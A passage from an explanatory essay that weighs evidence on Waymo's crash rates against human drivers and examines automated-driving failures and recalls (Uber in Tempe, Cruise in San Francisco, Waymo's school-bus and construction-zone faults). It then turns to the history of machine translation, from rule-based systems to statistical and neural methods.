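Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Its rate of injury crashes was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The IIHS researchers' judgement of which incidents were reportable could have affected the result. For Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate, 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they excluded would have had to be reportable. Across all operators, the federal files mention police involvement in only 16% of the excluded incidents. Jang had a language model apply a similar written test and classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Raising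 Waymo's rate in the same proportion gives about 1.6 crashes per million miles, still 61% below the rate for human drivers.

The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Injury crashes are a different measure, but the early Austin result looks like chance variation.

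Small numbers also limit the study's conclusions about particular kinds of crash. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, a clear difference even though Waymo had only two such crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but it had only three, so the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times the human rate.

### Objections to the comparisons

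*Waymo has a stake in the answer.* It supplies the mileage data, even for the IIHS study, and writes the accounts of its own crashes. Jang found that in 18 of 241 crashes where the federal files record an injury, the operator's account didn't mention the injury. Waymo points out that crash reporting is compulsory, that NHTSA can act against a company that reports inconsistently, and that anyone can download the data behind its figures.

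The choice of human benchmark worries me more than the crash counts. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area and Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

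A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's latest injury-crash rates, which include minor injuries that might never be reported to the police, with the lower IIHS figures for humans.

| City | Waymo, through June 2026 | Human, IIHS, 2021–2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.27 | −47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 1.73 | −50% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.33 | −58% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 1.42 | −63% |

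This mismatch biases the comparison against Waymo, but its cars still do much better than human drivers. The choice of benchmark affects the size of the advantage much more than who has it.

*Many of the cars are empty*, so they have no occupants to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Their crashes caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied Waymo cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone.

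That concerns injuries per crash, though, and Waymo also has fewer crashes. If all 64 cars had been occupied, and people had been hurt as often as in the cars that were, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 75% to 66%, counting crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes for both Waymo and the benchmark. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are also down, by 82%. Empty cars also can't explain why Waymo injured fewer people outside them. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while the benchmark predicts about 94.

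Driving without passengers is another problem, and it gets less attention. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If Waymo drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, it has about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, and its advantage over the human benchmark falls from 82% to 64%. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. At these rates, the benefit would reverse only if Waymo drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced.

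*The cars drive in easy conditions.* Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that the cars are likely "quite safer" in most conditions, but only where the companies are allowed to operate today. The benchmarks partly account for these easy conditions, because they use human crashes from the same mild places and exclude freeways. Waymo's cars also drive at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

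But the match isn't complete. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes (although the human records often lacked a speed limit). Slow city streets may have more minor collisions and fewer severe ones than fast suburban roads, so this difference could favour either side. Waymo's neighbourhood weighting should help, but it uses annual traffic averages, so it can't adjust for time of day. Data from mild weather also can't show how safe the cars are in snow, whichever benchmark is used.

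The average driver is a low standard for comparison because human crash rates include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, an otherwise admiring article, calls for a comparison with cars of the same age that have modern driver aids. Swiss Re made such a comparison using cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

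There is no equivalent comparison for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo, they would need 82% fewer airbag crashes than drivers as a whole, which some very careful drivers may manage. Someone deciding whether a city should allow robotaxis will want to compare them with the drivers they would replace, while a careful driver choosing between her own car and a Waymo has reason to want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

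### Tesla and the other operators

None of these comparisons with human drivers covers Tesla's driverless service. Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Austin only on 3 September 2026, with dozens of cars, according to an Associated Press story published by NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The federal investigation is about the car's missing steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedals, and doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

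Individual crash reports can show what went wrong, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of driverless miles. Miles driven with a person supervising in the car can't be substituted, because that person may prevent crashes. Even with no injury crashes, a new service in Austin would need roughly 920,000 driverless miles before the 95% upper limit on its injury-crash rate fell below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the city. With no serious-injury crashes, it would need about 18 million miles to meet the same test for those crashes.

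The same gap affects Zoox, which had 18 crashes in California in 2026, according to the L.A. Times. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered enough mileage data for the study.

Finding the driverless crashes in the federal files takes care because companies record the type of driver differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, entered "remote". Jang found that a search for "none" in the files for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

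Jang's method works without the missing mileage data by comparing how often cars hit others from behind with how often they are hit. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking car for every struck car. Driverless cars were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, though its interval runs from zero to nearly one to two. So the other operators' cars also seem to have hit others from behind less often than they were hit. The ratio can't show whether the cars crashed more or less often overall, and if a car gets hit more because it brakes abruptly, the ratio makes it look better than it is.

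### Which claims hold

On the surface streets of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo's cars have substantially fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than human drivers. This finding holds across different researchers, benchmarks and data sources. I trust the exact figure of 82% much less than the claim that the reduction is large. Evidence from Austin and Atlanta suggests the same but covers far fewer miles. Serious-injury crashes also appear to be much rarer, but there were only three, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

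Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to make a statistical claim about deaths. The L.A. Times describes three fatal crashes that involved its cars. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Of Waymo's reported collisions, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and there is no good count of how often human drivers have bumps that small. These figures also don't support claims about driving on freeways or in snow. It is not known whether Tesla, Zoox and the newer services are safer than human drivers.

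## How do automated driving systems fail, and do the repairs hold?

Federal investigations and recall filings are the best evidence of why automated driving systems fail and whether companies have fixed the causes. A low crash rate doesn't show either. In a *recall* of a driverless car, the company notifies NHTSA that its software has a safety defect, then usually sends an update to every car it runs, so the cars seldom have to go to a garage.

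### Losing track of a pedestrian: Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

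The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its category (a vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane). Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them it couldn't detect that she was moving, and it assigned no goal to objects in the category "other".

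| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
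| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time she was walking across the road, and a line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking didn't intervene because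 it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the category changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. By rough calculation, the hardest permitted braking, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph under the old limit and about 23 mph under the new one.

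To check the repair, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the software now recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence about that one crash, but weaker evidence about others, because the developers already knew about this crash when they changed the software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about roads like the one in Tempe.

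### The wrong picture after a crash: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The failures began before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was walking across the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned predictor estimated that she would be out of the way in time. The software then predicted that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them. After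 the collision, it lost track of her, although a camera had recorded the impact.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The car sent its braking command half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph. In its public summary of the findings, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her", which is true only given the car's slow response.

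The software then misread the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to stay put after some kinds of collision and to clear the road after others, including side impacts. So about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again towards a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated car is designed to reach when it can't continue. A mapping error contributed, since the car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move over. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped when it did only because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

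Exponent found no broken hardware and no software malfunction in the ordinary sense. It also accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise tried to show the officials a video that included the dragging but didn't mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Outsiders rely heavily on an operator's own account of what its cars did.

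Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 cars, states that the company's update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It estimates that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars but never resumed driverless service, so the repair was never used without a person on board.

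The recall dealt only with what the car does after a collision. NHTSA had opened its inquiry on the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's shutdown (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### A rule that depends on context: Waymo and school buses

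Going round a stopped vehicle when the way is clear is often sensible, but passing a stopped school bus with its lights flashing is usually illegal.

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo first said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible (ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*).

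By December Waymo had found another problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature, already in the software for some time, that keeps the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting correctly for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the predictions it uses changed.

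Waymo traced the fault in October and updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

This fault can't explain every incident, because Atlanta's schools had recorded them since May, three months before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district had counted 20 citations in Austin alone by 1 December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one Austin case in which a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

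On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at the start and end of the school day until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, a claim that Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports without figures.

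The incidents continued. By late January 2026 the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, as Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The January case in Austin in which a remote worker answered a car's query wrongly had a different cause, and stopping the software from treating the car as an obstruction would not have prevented it. (Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).)

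On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy worked. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had updated every car. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

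We can't tell from either side's figure whether the repair worked. NHTSA's count shows that violations didn't stop in November 2025, but not that they were as frequent as before. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the period after the repair was much longer and the fleet was growing. The schools' tallies rose from about 25 around the time of the repair to 32 by late January, so most of the post-repair incidents in NHTSA's count must have happened after late January or never appeared in those tallies.

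Waymo's eight months without a citation include the summer holiday, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and some of Waymo's newer cities may monitor their buses less closely than Austin does. But Austin's buses carry cameras, and school had been back for more than two months when Waymo made the statement, so the lack of citations is evidence of improvement there. A much better measure would be illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after each release. Waymo's cars record the data needed to calculate it.

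### When the road changes: construction zones and floods

A stored map and millions of miles of ordinary driving both suggest that a freeway lane is open. When a road crew closes the lane, the car has to give more weight to the cones and sign than to the map and past driving. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do this.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that entered a construction zone that month, said it sped up despite the signs and flashing lights (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways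 after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. In its filing, it attributed the problem to the software failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the software doesn't register that the lane is closed, while in the second it may register the cones and still steer between them to avoid another hazard, such as a vehicle stopped ahead. The filing doesn't include how often each fault occurred, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the update addressed the right one.

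The update was meant to improve recognition, change the priorities, and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A row of patrol cars in moving traffic may not have triggered that detection.

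California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety reports that the department linked the new incursions to the similar ones on 18 May. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

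The June repair was meant to keep Waymo's cars out of construction zones, but they drove into them again, so road workers could not rely on it. It may still have made such incursions rarer. Waymo expanded its freeway service in August and September, and nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without knowing how many construction zones its cars passed correctly.

The number of cars involved is also worrying, with seven on one day and three on another. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one mishandles a layout of cones, the next to arrive probably will too. Human drivers also make mistakes at cones, but they differ more from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

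Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 cars. While Waymo worked on a final remedy, it kept them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Such a restriction takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on new learned behaviour, but someone has to predict where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions were apparently too narrow.

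### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries.

Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the faster braking made the impact much less severe.

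Waymo compares its car with a human driver "in this same situation", which presumably means one approaching at the same speed. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether the car should have been doing 17 mph there at all. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including their speed.

A small reduction in approach speed can prevent a collision. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If that driver was doing 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. From 13 mph, the same driver would have stopped in about 7.9 metres, before reaching the child. On the same assumptions, the Waymo car would also have stopped in time from 13 mph. Other plausible reaction times give similar results.

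University of San Francisco researcher William Riggs made the opposite point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026). He said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, while many people don't, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. So Waymo's car probably did better than an attentive person driving at 17 mph, and much better than someone speeding. It did worse than a cautious parent, who would have crept past the double-parked cars because children were nearby. NHTSA's question about speed concerns that last comparison, which Waymo's model doesn't address.

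### Why it is hard to confirm a repair

Riggs also told KQED that Waymo can send software patches to its whole fleet, so it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Updating every car is an advantage that driver education can't match, but the same error can have several causes, and fixing one leaves the others in place. In Austin, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The causes included a feature for getting out of a bus's way and a wrong answer from a remote worker. In the first publicised Atlanta case, Waymo blamed a poor view of the bus.

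Developers test a repair on the failures they know about. Uber replayed the Tempe crash, and Cruise said that, with the repair, its car would have stayed put. A repair could pass such a test and still fail if the pedestrian were in a wheelchair or had fallen a metre further to the left. Developers can vary the scene in simulation, and Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable circumstances, but somebody has to choose which variations to try.

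Repairs can also cause new faults. Waymo's school-bus problem got worse after an update to a different part of the software, presumably meant to improve its predictions. Testing those predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, because it came from how an older feature used them. Companies can guard against this by rerunning a large library of past situations after every change, but that would have caught the bus fault only if the library included stopped school buses and the test checked that the car stayed stopped until the stop arm folded away. The freeway repair carries a similar risk because it changed the balance between avoiding construction zones and avoiding other hazards. Too large a change could make the car worse at avoiding a stalled truck.

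Some events are simply too rare for a quick test on the road. If a failure happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. That probability falls to 5% when

$$\lambda N = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$$

A fleet must therefore drive about three times the old average distance between failures, without the failure recurring, before we can be reasonably confident that it has become rarer. For the fault that Cruise estimated would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, that distance is 30 million to 300 million miles. At 2 million miles a week, the figure NHTSA gave for Waymo in late 2025, a fleet would take between 15 weeks and nearly three years to cover it. The operator would release new software several times over the longer period, and each release could bring the fault back.

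Rarity is a much weaker excuse for school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the cars had been illegally passing one bus in every thousand, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the rate had fallen, and the fleet could reach that number in a week or two. This test works for the average encounter, but buses seen at an awkward angle or on the far side of a five-lane road are rarer and need a separate count.

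### How few injuries and repeated violations can both be true

When asked about the school-bus investigation in December 2025, Waymo cited its overall safety record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record is impressive, but it does not show whether Waymo had fixed the school-bus problem.

Most illegal passes of a school bus hurt nobody, whoever is driving. The law protects the occasional child who runs across without looking, trusting that the traffic has stopped. If one illegal pass in a hundred injured a child, the 32 passes that schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded by January would cause about 0.3 injuries on average. Waymo's record through June 2026 contains 183 injury crashes, so even a serious weakness around school buses would barely change the total. Counting violations separately can reveal the weakness before a child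 gets hurt.

This doesn't mean that Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. Human drivers break the same law, as five did beside the Waymo car in Austin. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but the company's filing doesn't give the rates. If Waymo's cars break the law less often per encounter, replacing human drivers with them would make children safer even though the violations continue. Austin's school district could still reasonably want the cars off the road at school hours until the company fixes a known fault.

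The injury record is even less useful for judging how driverless cars handle construction zones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about California's complaint that driverless cars enter lanes where people are working.

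## How did machine translation come to run on learned patterns?

Researchers tried for about forty years to translate with hand-written rules before most of them turned to learning from existing translations. Yet one of the field's founding documents had already suggested a statistical approach.

Weaver (1949) suggested in *Translation*, a memorandum from the Rockefeller Foundation, that a computer might translate a Russian article by treating it as English "coded in some strange symbols". He drew on a wartime case in which a mathematician deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the mathematician had used the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and thought a computer might approach the Russian article in the same way.

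Weaver also proposed using a word's neighbours to work out its meaning. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, but a reader who can see $N$ words on either side will usually know which. He saw that a dictionary couldn't list every such phrase, because a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 8 billion sequences of three words and 32 million billion sequences of five. He therefore called for statistical studies of how meaning depends on context. He thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, but that a process with a known percentage of error was possible.

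### Dictionaries and rules

The first machine translation systems used rules rather than learned patterns. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins's reconstruction in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), its dictionary held 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and some numerical codes. Six rules used the codes to choose an equivalent and put the words in order.

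To translate *vyelyichyina ugla* as "magnitude of angle", the program copied out "magnitude", the only equivalent it had for the first word. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", so its code triggered a check of the ending that followed. The code for the ending *-a* selected "angle", while *-ya* would have selected "coal". The ending *-a* was also translated as "of", which another rule moved in front of "angle". This method worked because the two Russian words have different endings. It would not have helped with a word like "fast", which looks the same in both senses.

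The newspapers quoted Léon Dostert of Georgetown, who forecast that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in "five, perhaps three, years". But the team had picked the sentences to suit a tiny dictionary, so the demonstration showed little about how the system would handle new text. Developers now avoid this mistake by testing systems on text kept out of training.

Ten years later, the US agencies funding this research asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it. Its report, ALPAC (1966), found the 1954 sentences more readable than newer systems' translations of ordinary scientific text. It included four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. In a list of plants, one system printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word can mean either. Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Two of the systems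 left many Russian words untranslated, in capitals, which was ugly but showed readers where the gaps were.

ALPAC also cited a test of how well people could use machine translations. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After post-editing (correction by a human translator), comprehension was still 13% lower. In the earth sciences, post-editing barely helped, narrowing the comprehension gap from 25% to 23%. Georgetown's own project had resorted to post-editing in 1962, and its post-edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

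Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not advocate further spending on machine translation research. According to Hutchins's *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2014), research in the United States nearly stopped for over a decade, although many people condemned the report as biased and short-sighted. ALPAC seems to have been right about the systems it examined, but it was much less right about demand. It found no pressing need for machine translation, but it was mostly considering the translation of Russian science for American readers. By the mid-1970s, multilingual governments and international companies had more to translate than their translators could handle.

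Rule-based systems did find uses. The US Air Force installed one called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission began using it in 1976 to translate its growing volume of documents. Canada's Météo did better because its task was narrower. It translated English weather bulletins into French, and these use few words, few meanings and few kinds of sentence. Kittredge (1981) reports that its output normally needed no revision. It sent the few sentences it could not analyse to a human translator. Like the pharmacy system MEDIC, it was useful partly because it could reject cases it was unable to handle.

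Canada still translates its weather bulletins by machine, but its present tool is built on bulletins that the team translated over the past 20 years, according to the Government of Canada's *Translating Mother Nature*. The rules are no longer used, but the work is still limited to weather and translators still oversee it.

### Learning from translated text

The shift to learned patterns came around 1990, when a group at IBM published results from Candide, a system with no rules of grammar or meaning. Peter Brown and colleagues set out the method in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). Their training examples came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.

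Given a French sentence $f$, the system looks for the English sentence $e$ that is most probable. By Bayes' rule, $P(e\mid f)=P(e)\,P(f\mid e)/P(f)$. Since $P(f)$ is the same for every candidate, the system can ignore it and choose

$$\hat e=\arg\max_e\;P(e)\,P(f\mid e)$$

This is called the *noisy-channel* formula, and it expresses Weaver's code-breaking idea mathematically. It treats the French sentence as a garbled version of an English one and selects the most probable English original.

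The formula has two parts. $P(e)$, the *language model*, measures how likely a sentence is as English, and developers can estimate it from English text alone, which is plentiful. $P(f\mid e)$, the *translation model*, measures how well the French fits the English, and it can be quite crude. The simplest of the IBM translation models ignores word order, so for *la maison bleue* it scores "the house blue" and "the blue house" equally. The language model scores "the blue house" higher because English writers rarely write "the house blue."

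The translation model has to estimate, without a dictionary, how likely each English word is to produce each French word. Suppose the only examples are *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". At the start, every English word has a 1/3 probability of producing each of the three French words.

In the first pair, *la* could have come from "the" or from "house". The two are equally likely so far, so each gets half the credit for *la*, and likewise for *maison*. The second pair works the same way. Across both pairs, "the" gets a credit of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for *la*, 1/2 for *maison* and 1/2 for *fleur*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "House" gets half a credit each for *la* and *maison*, so each has a new probability of 0.5.

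After one round, *la* is already the most likely partner for "the", because the two occur together in both pairs. In the next round, "house" is twice as likely as "the" to have produced *maison*, so it gets two thirds of the credit for that word. As "house" gets more of the credit for *maison*, "the" is left with a larger share of the credit for *la*.

| Probability that | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
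|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| "the" produces *maison* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "house" produces *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| "house" produces *maison* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The procedure (*expectation-maximisation*) depends on each word appearing alongside different words in different sentences. If *la maison* / "the house" were the only example, the credit would stay at one half however many times the procedure was repeated. This is one reason languages with little translated text are so hard for such systems.

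Word-by-word probabilities still fail when several words have a single meaning together. *Phrase-based* systems, which became dominant in the 2000s, used the word alignments to extract matching sequences of several words. A system that has stored "once a day" with *una vez al día* is much less likely to produce the Spanish for "eleven times per day", the error on the medicine label described earlier. To translate a sentence, the system split it into stored phrases, tried different translations and orders, and kept the combination with the best overall score. But it used little context beyond the current phrase and the few words before it, so a verb could easily fail to agree with a subject ten words back.

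Hutchins attributes the success of statistical methods to large collections of text, free software and widely accepted automatic scores for translation quality. Researchers also no longer needed to know the languages well. Rules remained useful for some jobs, such as changing word order between English and Japanese, so many systems combined the two. According to Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026), Google Translate was statistical when it opened in 2006, and its language models were built from counts of words and short phrases across trillions of words. Google switched to neural networks in 2016.

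### How neural translation works

A neural translator replaces the table of phrases with a single trained network. It has two parts, an *encoder* that processes the source sentence and a *decoder* that writes the translation. Here is how one might turn "The blue house" into *La maison bleue*:

1. Software splits the sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An unusual word such as "dropperful", which defeated the pharmacy program in the Bronx, might become "dropper" and "ful". The network represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers learned in training.
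2. The encoder adjusts each vector to take account of the others, so that the one for "blue" also carries the information that it describes a house.
3. The decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. Suppose *La* has the highest, and the system writes it.
4. The decoder calculates the probabilities again, now using the source sentence and *La*. The system writes *maison*, then repeats the process and writes *bleue*, in the feminine form to match *maison*.
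5. It stops when the most probable next token is a marker for the end of the text.

In symbols, the probability of a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

(Many systems keep several partial translations going and choose the best at the end, since the likeliest opening doesn't always lead to the likeliest sentence.)

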